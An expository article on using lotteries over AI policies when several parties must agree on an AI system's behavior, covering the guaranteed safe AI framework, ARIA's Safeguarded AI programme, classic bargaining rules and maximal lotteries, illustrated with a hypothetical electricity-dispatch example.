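# Randomized policies and lotteries in multi-party bargaining over AI behavior

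## Parties, policies and lotteries

When one AI system affects several people or organizations, they may have to agree on how it will behave. One option is a randomized agreement, in which the parties list complete rules of conduct for the system, assign each a probability, and let a random draw select the one it will follow. The study of such agreements uses ideas from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about how parties share the gains from cooperation, and from social choice theory, which is about turning many individuals' preferences into one decision.

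Parties may need a settlement even when they all act in good faith and understand the issues. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that some disagreement about an AI system's behavior is inevitable once its actions affect more than one person. The usual training method, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, does not specify how to combine the ratings of people who want different things. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) pose the same problem for systems that act over many steps, where each individual measures success differently and so prefers different behavior. They recommend using methods from voting theory to find one collective policy.

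A party to a bargain can walk away, whereas a voter on the losing side has to live with the result. The party compares every proposal with what it would get without an agreement and refuses any that is worse. Bargaining therefore fits cases where organizations are still deciding whether to hand a shared task to an AI system at all.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

To bargain sensibly over policies, parties need some idea of what each policy would do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of engineering approaches that would supply this knowledge in mathematical form. The paper starts from the premise that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures. It notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day.

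The framework has three parts. A *world model* is a formal description of the system's surroundings. For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of what happens next, or a set of probability distributions if the modelers cannot justify a single one. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of what must not happen. In the paper's notation, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that no power line overloads. A *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or bounds that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within a permissible range. A *verified policy* has a proof that it meets the specification relative to the world model, or a proven bound on the probability that it does.

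Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantees they provide, with improvised testing at level 1. They place strong guarantees at level 8 and above, where a finite run shows how much of the system's state space remains unexamined. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 adds that humans can read and check the proof.

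Even a level 10 proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 90 percent.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and this one at least makes them explicit, and that an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The last reply is the weakest, because a machine might have an accurate model that no human could write or audit. But the objection applies much less to bounded technical settings, and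 engineers already build models by hand for aircraft controllers.

Bargaining can enter the framework in two places. Under its definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and people differ about risk. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system could satisfy completely, so that there is no endless pressure to score higher. Many policies may therefore pass the same specification while benefiting quite different people, and someone still has to choose among them.

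The framework may also make it easier for parties who distrust each other to reach agreements, because each can check a proof certificate for itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties. They credit the ratification of those treaties in significant part to the parties' ability to verify one another's activities. The comparison supports a claim about compliance, but it does not help the parties decide what to agree on.

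### A British call for bargaining solutions

That gap became a funding topic in October 2024. David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the behavior of other AI systems against world models and specifications. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months, to work on the social side of the programme.

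One of the problems ARIA listed was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals, risk tolerances and preferences are irreconcilable. It suggested two approaches. Researchers could merge the parties' separate demands (states that the system should reach or avoid) into one score for a whole course of events. Or they could use a form of machine learning that pursues several objectives at once to map the outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing, and then find a policy that implements the bargaining solution. In the same call, ARIA asked how to elicit societal risk curves, which relate the size of accidents to how often a society will tolerate them.

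ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the resulting grants lists six teams. Most work on related subjects such as law-following AI, the governance of AI developers, and privacy-preserving verification. Markus Brill's team, which has a project on aggregating safety preferences for AI systems, is the closest to the bargaining question.

The programme then abandoned a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the programme's leaders explained that they now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon by default. The applications work later turned towards cybersecurity. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled a planned second call for applications in physical infrastructure but did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. The six social teams are among the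 tooling teams, so the change of focus did not end their work.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann still lists quantitative bargaining solutions as a research interest, and extends that interest to cases where information about the parties' preferences is partial or uncertain. She also keeps the dispatch of energy systems as a possible application. But she considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, reports that the tooling part has already committed its funds, and expects the programme to end in late 2027. The bargaining question remains a theoretical interest, but the physical applications in which someone might have tested an answer are now further off.

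*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), co-written by Brill and two other members of his team, studies which options a society should regard as acceptable at all. One of its opening examples is an autonomous energy grid, whose operators must decide which dispatch actions the system may take without human approval. Each voter reports a utility for every option and says which options she accepts. The procedure can then exclude an option because too few voters accept it, because it harms a cohesive minority too much, or because a decisively better option exists. Minorities get roughly proportional protection, so a group making up a fifth of the voters should be able to block up to a fifth of the options, the ones that harm it most.

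The output is a set of acceptable options, which may include every option or none. Dong and colleagues leave the choice within that set to a later step, where bargaining over policies takes place, with or without a lottery.

### An example: dispatching electricity

In a hypothetical district, an AI system would dispatch electricity, deciding from minute to minute which generators run, when batteries charge, and whose demand waits when supply is short. A residents' body and a factory association must both consent before anyone switches the system on. Engineers have produced three candidate policies, and the verifier has confirmed that each keeps the lines within their limits and the hospitals supplied, to the specification's standard. The policies differ in how they treat everyone else during a shortage.

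| Option | What happens in a shortage | Residents' body | Factory association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Homes come first; factories cut production | 1 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | Factories come first; homes wait | 0.2 | 1 |
| Policy C | Homes and factories share every shortage | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| No agreement | The AI system stays off and the old manual dispatch continues | 0 | 0 |

Policy C gives each side only a little more than half of what its favorite policy would give, because a half-supplied production line may have to stop anyway and homes still lose heating on some evenings.

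The numbers are *utilities*, which measure how much an option is worth to a party. No agreement has a utility of 0, and the party's best policy has a utility of 1. If a party follows the *expected utility* rule, it values a gamble at the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The factory association's utility of 0.2 for policy A then means that it would be equally content with A and with a gamble that has a 0.2 probability of B and a 0.8 probability of no agreement.

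### Basic terms

A *policy* is a complete rule for what the AI system does in each situation. Under a deterministic policy, the same history of observations and actions always leads to the same next action. Dalrymple and colleagues define policies more broadly, as rules that return a probability distribution over actions, which allows *step-by-step randomization*. A dispatcher with such a policy might toss a coin in every shortage to decide whether homes or factories go first.

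A *lottery over policies*, or mixture, instead selects one policy at random at the start, with agreed probabilities, and the system follows that policy to the end of the run. The policies it may select are its *components*.

The *utility vector* of a policy lists what the policy is worth to each party. Policy A's utility vector is (1, 0.2), with the residents' body first. The *disagreement point* is the vector of what the parties get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Each party can refuse a policy that is worth less to it than no agreement. If the old manual dispatch were worth 0.3 to the factories on the same scale, the association would refuse policy A, which gives them only 0.2.

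An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. If the parties consider only policies A, B and C, all three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another makes at least one party worse off. This may change when lotteries are added to the available alternatives.

Suppose the parties agree to run A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The residents' body has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the factory association has 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.4. The lottery is therefore worth (0.8, 0.4) *ex ante*, or before the draw. *Ex post*, or after the draw, the district lives under either A or B, so the parties get (1, 0.2) or (0.2, 1), never (0.8, 0.4). Varying the probabilities over all the components produces every weighted average of their utility vectors, and these averages form the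 vectors' *convex hull*.

### Three bargaining rules

The parties must still choose one of the possible outcomes, and three rules from bargaining theory are standard reference points for doing so. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two parties' expected utilities under a proposed agreement, and let d₁ and d₂ be their utilities at the disagreement point. Let b₁ and b₂ be the highest utility each party could get from any agreement that leaves neither worse off than disagreement. All three rules extend to more than two parties.

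The *Nash solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over disagreement:

maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

A party that gains nothing brings the whole product to zero, so the rule avoids agreements that leave someone with next to nothing.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, picks the best agreement at which all parties get the same fraction t of their largest possible gain:

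maximize t, where t = (u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

The *relative utilitarian solution* adds these fractions up and does not mind if they are unequal:

maximize (u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

Every rule would select the same agreement if one party doubled all its utilities or added ten to each, so none of them requires judging whether a resident's satisfaction is greater than a factory owner's. The dispatch example already sets disagreement at 0 and each party's best policy at 1. On that scale, the Nash solution maximizes u₁ × u₂, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the highest point at which u₁ = u₂, and the relative utilitarian solution maximizes u₁ + u₂.

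The rules apply a formula to expected utilities, and this choice can change the score. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) models an AI system that sets policy for a whole society, such as tax rates. It also considers sums, products and minimums of individual utilities, but it applies the formula to each state the society might reach and then averages the results. For the lottery with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the product of the expected utilities is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Taking the product separately under A and under B, and then averaging, gives 0.2. The order makes no difference for a sum, which is 1.2 either way.

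## Checking whether mixing policies helps

The residents' body and the factory association can choose among three deterministic policies, each with its own utility vector. Lotteries over these policies give them infinitely many expected outcomes to choose from. They can use simple arithmetic to check whether any lottery gives both sides higher expected utility than the best compromise of the three policies.

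### From a list of policies to a convex hull

Suppose there are k candidate policies and n parties, and policy i is worth uⱼ(i) to party j. A lottery selects policy i with probability pᵢ, and the probabilities add up to 1.

1. A party that follows the expected utility rule values the lottery at p₁uⱼ(1) + … + pₖuⱼ(k).
2. All parties face the same draw, so the same probabilities appear in every party's sum. The lottery's utility vector is therefore p₁u(1) + … + pₖu(k), which is a weighted average of the policies' utility vectors.
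3. Any weights that define a weighted average can also serve as probabilities. Lotteries therefore reach every point in the convex hull of the utility vectors, and no point outside it.

The argument depends on the expected utility rule in step 1, and it can fail for parties with other attitudes to risk. The draw must also be independent of everything else that affects the outcome. If the parties used the first week's weather to choose the policy, policy A might run only in mild winters, and its average utility over all winters would be the wrong number to use.

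In the dispatch example, a fair draw between A and B gives the residents' body an expected ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6, and the factory association gets the same. Policy C gives each of them 0.55. Both sides therefore do better in expectation with the draw, so C is Pareto-optimal among the three policies but not once lotteries are available. If the draw picks A with probability p, the expected values are 0.2 + 0.8p for the residents' body and 1 − 0.8p for the factory association. Both exceed 0.55 whenever p is between 0.4375 and 0.5625, so the draw does not have to be exactly fair.

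With more policies or more parties, the same check becomes a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve routinely. To test whether some lottery beats policy C for everyone, choose the probabilities and a number t so as to

maximize t, subject to p₁uⱼ(1) + … + pₖuⱼ(k) ≥ uⱼ(C) + t for every party j

If the largest possible t is positive, some lottery leaves every party better off than under C by at least that amount. In the example, the largest t is 0.05.

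An equivalent test uses weights on the parties. No lottery beats C for every party if and only if some set of nonnegative weights, not all zero, gives C the highest weighted sum of utilities among the candidates. If the residents have weight w and the factories 1 − w, policy A scores 0.2 + 0.8w and policy B scores 1 − 0.8w. For any w, at least one of these is 0.6 or more, while C always scores 0.55, so no weights give C the highest sum.

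If C were worth 0.65 to each side, it would be the best policy under equal weights, and no lottery could improve on it for both. Lotteries would still offer new trade-offs. For example, a fair draw between A and C would be worth (0.825, 0.425), which might suit parties who had agreed to favor the residents somewhat.

A single party never needs a lottery, because a lottery's expected value is a weighted average of its options' values and cannot exceed the best of them. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) explain how this changes when there are several objectives. They use the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. When two policies are each better on a different objective, neither is best overall, and a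 lottery between them can give an average outcome that is Pareto-optimal and that no deterministic policy provides.

In their example, a system goes left or right once, and the choice imposes costs on one of two objectives forever after. If each step's cost counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, the total costs are (9, 0) or (0, 9), and a coin toss gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5). The coin toss adds a middle option where there was none, but it doesn't beat either deterministic policy on both objectives. The district gains more from the draw between A and B, because that draw beats a compromise already on the list.

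### How many policies a lottery needs

A real dispatcher could follow any of an enormous number of rules, and it could also randomize at every step. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) give the most general results on which expected outcomes are possible and how complicated a lottery has to be to reach them.

The setting is a Markov decision process with d payoffs. Each payoff assigns a number to every complete run of the system, so one party's utility can be one payoff. The "pure strategies" are deterministic policies, and mixing them means choosing one by lottery.

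In their introductory example, a commuter can cycle to work or try to catch a train during a strike that makes long delays likely. She wants to arrive within 40 time units as often as possible and to keep her average travel time short. Her deterministic options are to cycle at once, to keep trying the train, or to try it a set number of times and then cycle. None of them gives her a probability above 90 percent of arriving within 40 time units while keeping the average below 27. A lottery between "always try the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" meets both targets.

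Main and Randour prove that if every policy has finite expected payoffs, the set of expected payoff vectors of all policies, including those that randomize at every step, is the convex hull of the vectors of deterministic policies. A lottery over finitely many deterministic policies can therefore match the expected payoffs of any policy. The condition holds for every bounded payoff, including probabilities of events, discounted sums and long-run averages of bounded rewards, and utilities on a bounded scale.

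The proof first turns any randomized policy into a lottery. Suppose the system draws all the random numbers it will need before the run begins. Its behavior is deterministic from then on, so the expected payoff of the randomized policy is an average over deterministic policies, possibly infinitely many. If this average lay some distance outside the convex hull, a straight line (or a plane, if there are three payoffs) would separate it from the hull. Under some weighting of the payoffs, the average would then score higher than every deterministic policy, which is impossible for an average of their scores.

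Points on the edge of the hull are harder to handle, because an infinite average might lie on an edge that finite averages only approach. Main and Randour handle these points by ranking the payoffs in strict order of priority, so that a lower-ranked payoff only breaks ties. They show that under any such ranking, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any given randomized one.

The theorem can fail when payoffs are infinite. In another of their examples, a system earns one unit for each step it waits, and it can stop waiting by moving to a target. A deterministic policy either reaches the target with a finite reward or waits forever. A randomized policy can instead stop after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on. This policy reaches the target with probability 1, and its expected reward is infinite because each possible stopping time adds 1/2. No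 finite lottery achieves both, although finite lotteries can reach the target with certainty and have an expected reward as large as one likes.

Main and Randour show that the lottery needs at most d + 1 deterministic policies when there are d payoffs. The bound comes from Carathéodory's theorem, by which any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions lies in the convex hull of at most d + 1 points of the set. In two dimensions, for example, any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

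Parties who want a Pareto-optimal outcome need at most d policies. A Pareto-optimal point lies on the boundary of the hull, so there is a line or plane through it with the whole hull on or behind it. If the lottery gave some probability to a policy strictly behind that line or plane, the average would fall behind it too, so every policy in the lottery must lie on it. Since it has only d − 1 dimensions, d policies are enough by Carathéodory's theorem. In the dispatch example, A and B lie on the line u₁ + u₂ = 1.2, and C lies behind it.

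Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove a similar bound for systems that observe only part of their surroundings and run for a fixed number of steps. The system must do well in each of n possible environments without knowing which one it is in, which is equivalent to pursuing n objectives. If any policy guarantees some minimum expected payoff in all n environments, a mixture of at most n deterministic policies guarantees it too.

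Two parties need only two deterministic policies in their mixture. Brice and colleagues note that a mixture could otherwise involve up to |A|^(|O|^k) of them, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and k the number of steps. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, that is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

Finding the right two can still be hard. Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given minimum is attainable is PSPACE-complete. A computer can decide it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but no known method is fast in every case. The problem is in the same complexity class when there is only one environment, so having to satisfy several parties does not move it into a harder class.

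The best lottery may contain none of the parties' favorite policies. In an example by Brice and colleagues, a system takes a single action from one of two possible starting states. Actions a and b are each best from one of the states, and a coin toss between them guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Actions c and d are not best from either state, but a coin toss between them guarantees 0.75. Negotiators who each propose only their favorite policy may therefore miss the best agreement.

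### Safety measures count as dimensions

If the agreement also has to match or improve on an average safety measure, that measure is another expected payoff and adds one to d, so the lottery may need another policy. With n parties and m safety measures, the lottery may need up to n + m + 1 policies to match a given payoff vector exactly, and up to n + m to do at least as well on every payoff.

Suppose the network operator in the hypothetical district allows power lines to run close to capacity for an average of at most 25 hours a year. The lines would do so for 20 hours under policy A, 40 under B and 10 under C. The fair draw between A and B averages 30 hours, which breaks the limit. To meet it, the draw would have to pick A with a probability of at least three-quarters, and the factory association would then get at most 0.4.

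Adding policy C solves the problem, because a lottery with probabilities 3/8 for A, 3/8 for B and 1/4 for C averages exactly 25 hours and is worth 0.5875 to each side. No lottery over two of the policies meets the limit and gives both sides as much. C was worse than the fair draw when the parties considered only their own utilities, but it becomes useful again once they have to count hours near capacity.

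### One draw or many

A dispatcher could also randomize in every shortage instead of once at the start. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods are equivalent if the decision-maker never forgets what it has observed and done. For any draw at the start, there is a step-by-step randomization that gives every course of events the same probability, and vice versa.

To turn a draw at the start into step-by-step choices, the system uses the following probability of taking action a after a history h:

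(probability of the policies that fit h and choose a next) / (probability of the policies that fit h)

Suppose a lottery picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. At the first shortage both policies fit the history, so homes go first with probability 3/4. If homes go first, only A still fits. The fraction is then (3/4) / (3/4) = 1, so homes go first in every later shortage. The system has in effect made the draw at the first shortage instead of at the start.

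This works only if the system keeps a record of what it did. A dispatcher without a record would randomize again at each shortage, so homes would go first in all of the first ten shortages with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. Under the lottery, that probability is 75 percent.

Conversely, tossing a fresh coin in each of ten shortages is equivalent to drawing once from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete schedules. If the shortages never end, there are infinitely many schedules, and a machine with finite memory could not reproduce most of them.

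*Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that Kuhn's theorem holds in only one direction when memory is finite, as it is in real computers. Step-by-step randomization can still imitate any draw among finitely many finite-memory policies, but it may need far more memory. The system has to record which policies still fit the history, and n policies have 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty subsets. Main and Randour construct cases that require this many memory states, which is 1,023 for ten policies and more than a million for twenty. The dispatcher choosing between A and B needs only three, for "both fit", "only A fits" and "only B fits".

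A draw among finitely many deterministic policies cannot always imitate a policy that randomizes at every step. If a system tosses a fair coin at every step forever, any particular infinite sequence of results has probability zero, because the probability halves with each toss. If the setting has no other source of chance, a draw among finitely many deterministic policies gives at least one complete sequence a positive probability, so it cannot reproduce the endless coin tossing.

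This does not contradict the 2025 theorem, because Kuhn's theorem is about the probabilities of whole sequences of events, while the parties in this bargain care about a few averages. A coin toss in every shortage has the same utility vector as some lottery over at most three deterministic policies, which might be schedules such as "homes first in every odd-numbered shortage" rather than A or B.

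The policies being mixed may themselves need memory. Main and Randour describe a system whose two payoffs discount the future at different rates. One kind of deterministic policy stays in one state for r rounds and then moves permanently to another. Setting r to 0, 1 and 2 gives the payoff vectors (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3.25, 1.5). All three are Pareto-optimal, and the system has to count to r to obtain them. Randomization cannot replace the counting, because any policy that allows more than one course of events misses all of these vectors. For many common objectives, though, including long-run averages, lotteries over finite-memory policies are enough.

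Limited memory causes a different problem when the parties want separate terms for different starting conditions. They might agree on one split of the benefits if the system starts in summer and another if it starts in winter. Both runs can later reach the same state, where a policy that considers only the current state and the time must treat them alike. Feinstein and colleagues show that sometimes no single policy of this kind can deliver all the agreed terms, even if each can be achieved alone.

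### When a lottery adds nothing

A lottery cannot extend a set of outcomes that is already convex. Suppose homes and factories could split a shortage in any proportion, and each side's utility rose linearly with its share. Giving homes a share s of the supply would be worth (0.2 + 0.8s, 1 − 0.8s), which equals the expected value of a lottery that picks A with probability s, so the parties could split the supply instead of gambling.

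Dividing the supply may also be better than the draw when the first units matter most, for example if half the usual electricity keeps the heating on and the other half runs appliances that can wait. If half the supply gave each side 0.7, sharing would beat the fair draw's 0.6. Lotteries are most useful when half of a resource is worth less than half as much as the whole, as in the district, where a half-supplied production line may have to stop.

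An initial draw also adds no new expected outcomes if the parties already allow every policy that randomizes step by step with full memory, since those policies already reach the whole convex hull. Full memory may not be necessary, because Feinstein and colleagues cite a result that, for discounted costs, randomized policies that depend only on the current state and the time reach every Pareto-optimal vector that policies with full memory can reach.

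This matters for guaranteed safe AI because Dalrymple and colleagues define policies broadly enough to include step-by-step randomization. If the parties could choose any policy under that definition, they would not need a lottery to improve their expected utilities. In practice they may have only a short list, perhaps because verification takes a lot of resources or because their verifier handles only deterministic policies. Blending the listed policies step by step would create a new policy that raises its own safety questions, whereas drawing once from the list selects a policy the engineers have already examined.

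The case for the draw therefore depends on which other policies are available. With only A, B and C, the fair draw gives each side an expected value of 0.6. If the engineers found a deterministic compromise worth 0.61 to both, no lottery over the four policies could improve on it for both sides.

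## Choosing the probabilities

In the hypothetical district, any draw that picks policy A with a probability between 0.4375 and 0.5625 is better for both sides than policy C. The residents' body wants that probability to be as high as possible, and the factory association wants it as low as possible. A bargaining rule settles the conflict by calculating the probabilities from the parties' utilities.

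### The Nash lottery

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over disagreement. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the parties can equally well solve

maximize log(U₁ − d₁) + … + log(Uₙ − dₙ), where Uⱼ = p₁uⱼ(1) + … + pₖuⱼ(k)

over all probabilities p₁, …, pₖ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The sum of logarithms is concave in the probabilities, so a lottery that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software finds it quickly.

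Nash's case for the product rule rests on four requirements. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) restates them for parties who bargain over lotteries. The agreement should leave no possible gains unused. It should treat the parties alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility. It should also stay the same if the parties lose options they had not chosen. Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four requirements when the set of possible utility vectors is convex, and lotteries make it convex.

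In the district, policies A and B each have a product of 0.2 and policy C has a product of 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so without lotteries the Nash solution is C. A draw that picks A with probability p, and B otherwise, has the product (0.2 + 0.8p) × (1 − 0.8p). The two factors add up to 1.2 for any p, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. This happens at p = 1/2, where the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Giving C some of the probability would lower the sum, so the Nash lottery is the fair draw between A and B.

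The parties can check a proposed Nash lottery without trusting whoever calculated it. For each policy i, they divide every party's gain under that policy by its expected gain under the lottery, and add up the results:

(u₁(i) − d₁) / (U₁ − d₁) + … + (uₙ(i) − dₙ) / (Uₙ − dₙ)

The lottery is the Nash solution if and only if no policy scores more than n, the number of parties. If a policy scored more than n, shifting a little probability to it would raise the sum of the logarithms. Under the fair draw, A and B both score 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, and C scores 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.83.

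Parties with unequal bargaining power can use the weighted version described in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025), which multiplies each logarithm by a weight. If the residents have a weight of 2/3 and the factories 1/3, the result is the lottery with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, which is worth 0.8 to the residents and 0.4 to the factories.

A limit on average risk is one more constraint on the probabilities. If the power lines may run close to capacity for at most 25 hours a year on average, the Nash lottery gives A a probability of 44.4 percent, B 35.2 percent and C 20.4 percent. This lottery is worth 0.627 to the residents and 0.553 to the factories. The limit moves the bargain in the residents' favor because policy B, which the factories prefer, strains the lines most.

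### Where the three rules differ

The parties can find the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery with a linear program that maximizes the smallest fraction any of them gets of its largest possible gain. Among the three deterministic policies, only C gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so the rule selects C. With lotteries, it switches to the fair draw, as the Nash solution does.

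By contrast, the relative utilitarian rule rejects C even without lotteries, because C has a sum of 1.1 while A, B and every draw between them have a sum of 1.2. The rule ranks all the options with a sum of 1.2 equally.

The rules also respond differently to a change in the disagreement point. Suppose the old manual dispatch were worth 0.3 to the factories instead of 0.

| Rule | Policies A, B and C only | With lotteries | With lotteries, if disagreement gives the factories 0.3 |
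|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | C | A 50%, B 50% | A 31%, B 69% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | C | A 50%, B 50% | A 38%, B 62% |
| Relative utilitarian | A or B | A, B or any draw between them | B |

All three rules now favor the factories, because the residents have to offer them more to get them to agree. The relative utilitarian rule favors them most and selects their favorite policy with certainty. The factories can now gain at most 0.7 and the residents at most 0.9, so a unit of utility is a larger fraction of the factories' possible gain. A party can therefore benefit from exaggerating what it would get without an agreement. Critch (2017) lists this incentive among the open problems of bargaining over AI systems in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

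Nash's fourth requirement separates his rule from Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nakada and Nakamura cite a well-known criticism by the economist William Thomson, who asked why a compromise should stay the same when the options removed are the ones that favored a particular party. Suppose a regulator capped the probability of policy B at one half. The fair draw would still be possible, so the Nash lottery would not change. But the factories' largest possible utility would fall from 1 to 0.775, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise the probability of A to about 60 percent. Which response is fairer depends on whether the factories had a legitimate claim to the lost options.

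Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses an L-shaped set of outcomes to show how much lotteries can change what both classic rules select. Each party's utility can be anything from 0 to 1, but at least one of the two must be no higher than some number x. Without lotteries, the Nash solution consists of the two tips of the L, (1, x) and (x, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the inner corner, (x, x). With lotteries, both rules select ((1 + x)/2, (1 + x)/2). If x is 0.2, the tips give the same utilities as policies A and B, and both rules with lotteries select (0.6, 0.6), the same as the fair draw. The corner is a poor choice even without lotteries, because either party could move from 0.2 to 1 without making the other worse off, so aiming for equal fractions is risky when the available outcomes leave gaps.

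Peitler objects that in both cases the original option is no longer chosen once lotteries become available. He proposes an axiom called "no benefit of randomization", which requires that anything a group would choose without lotteries remain among its choices with them. He argues that a rational arbitrator would never strictly prefer a coin flip to both of its outcomes. He proves that the relative utilitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and five others.

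The district's numbers show how his proof works for two parties:

1. Start with A, B, no agreement, and two outcomes that give one party 1 and the other 0. Only A and B are Pareto-optimal, and their positions are mirror images, so a rule that treats the parties alike must choose both.
2. By the new axiom, A and B remain among the choices when lotteries become available.
3. A second axiom requires that if two outcomes are both choices, so is any lottery between them. The choices are now all the outcomes with a sum of 1.2.
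4. A weaker form of Nash's fourth requirement allows the group to discard options without changing its choice among the rest, as long as each party's best possible utility stays the same. From the list of A, B and C, the group must therefore choose A and B, which have the highest sum.

The remaining axiom, independence from units, extends the result to parties with other utility scales.

The relative utilitarian rule does not set the probabilities when the policies tie, which is when the parties need them. Small measurement errors can also break the tie. If the factories valued policy A at 0.21 instead of 0.2, the rule would select A with certainty, and at 0.19 it would select B. The Nash lottery would barely change, since at 0.21 its probability for A would rise from 50 to about 51 percent. This stability is a practical argument for the Nash rule when parties know their utilities only roughly.

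The same calculations work for three parties. Suppose there are three policies, each worth 1 to one party and 0.1 to the other two. Any single policy has a Nash product of 0.01. An equal draw among all three is worth (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4 to each party, which gives a product of 0.064. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select this draw. A draw between only two of the policies would give the third party 0.1. The equal draw is worth less to each party as more parties join. With ten parties and ten such policies, it is worth only 0.19 to each, so even a deterministic compromise worth just 0.2 to each party would beat it.

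### When the parties can only compare options

All of these rules depend on how much each party gains, which people often cannot put into numbers. Those numbers are unnecessary if two parties can choose only among their two favorite policies, no agreement and lotteries over these, and each favorite leaves the other party exactly as well off as disagreement would. De Clippel's analysis implies that the Nash lottery is then a fair draw between the two favorites, whatever the parties' attitudes to risk. The district's list also contains a compromise, and each side gets 0.2 from the other's favorite policy, so the sizes of the gains matter there.

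AI developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why one comparison per person is not enough for the Nash rule. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The Nash rule multiplies people's utilities, so it favors the first answer, but each answer wins half of the comparisons. A population indifferent between the two answers would produce the same data. According to work that Halpern and colleagues review, two comparisons per person can be enough to apply the rule if preferences have a suitable structure.

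*Maximal lotteries* need only the comparisons. For options a and b, let the margin M(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if it has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery q:

Σ p(a) M(a, b) q(b) ≥ 0, where the sum runs over all pairs of options a and b

It is enough to check p against each single option. A maximal lottery always exists, and a linear program can find one. If one option beats every other by majority, it gets probability 1.

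Randomization is needed when majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people choose a color. Four rank red above blue above green, three rank blue above green above red, and two rank green above red above blue. Red beats blue by 6 to 3, blue beats green by 7 to 2, and green beats red by 5 to 4, so the margins are 3, 5 and 1. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so red gets 5/9, blue 1/9 and green 3/9. The lottery's expected margin against red is 1/9 × (−3) + 3/9 × 1 = 0, and it is also zero against blue and green.

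Green gets three times blue's probability, although fewer people rank it first. Blue's probability is low because it loses by a wide margin to red, the most likely result of the draw. Drawing a person at random and adopting her favorite color would instead give red 4/9, blue 3/9 and green 2/9.

Maximal lotteries suit large electorates better than two-party bargains. If the residents' body and the factory association submit only rankings of the three policies, every comparison is a tie at one vote each, and every lottery is maximal. The definition also leaves out the disagreement point, so a majority can impose an option that leaves the minority worse off than it would be with no agreement. Parties with a veto would have to remove such options beforehand.

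### Training a language model by self-play

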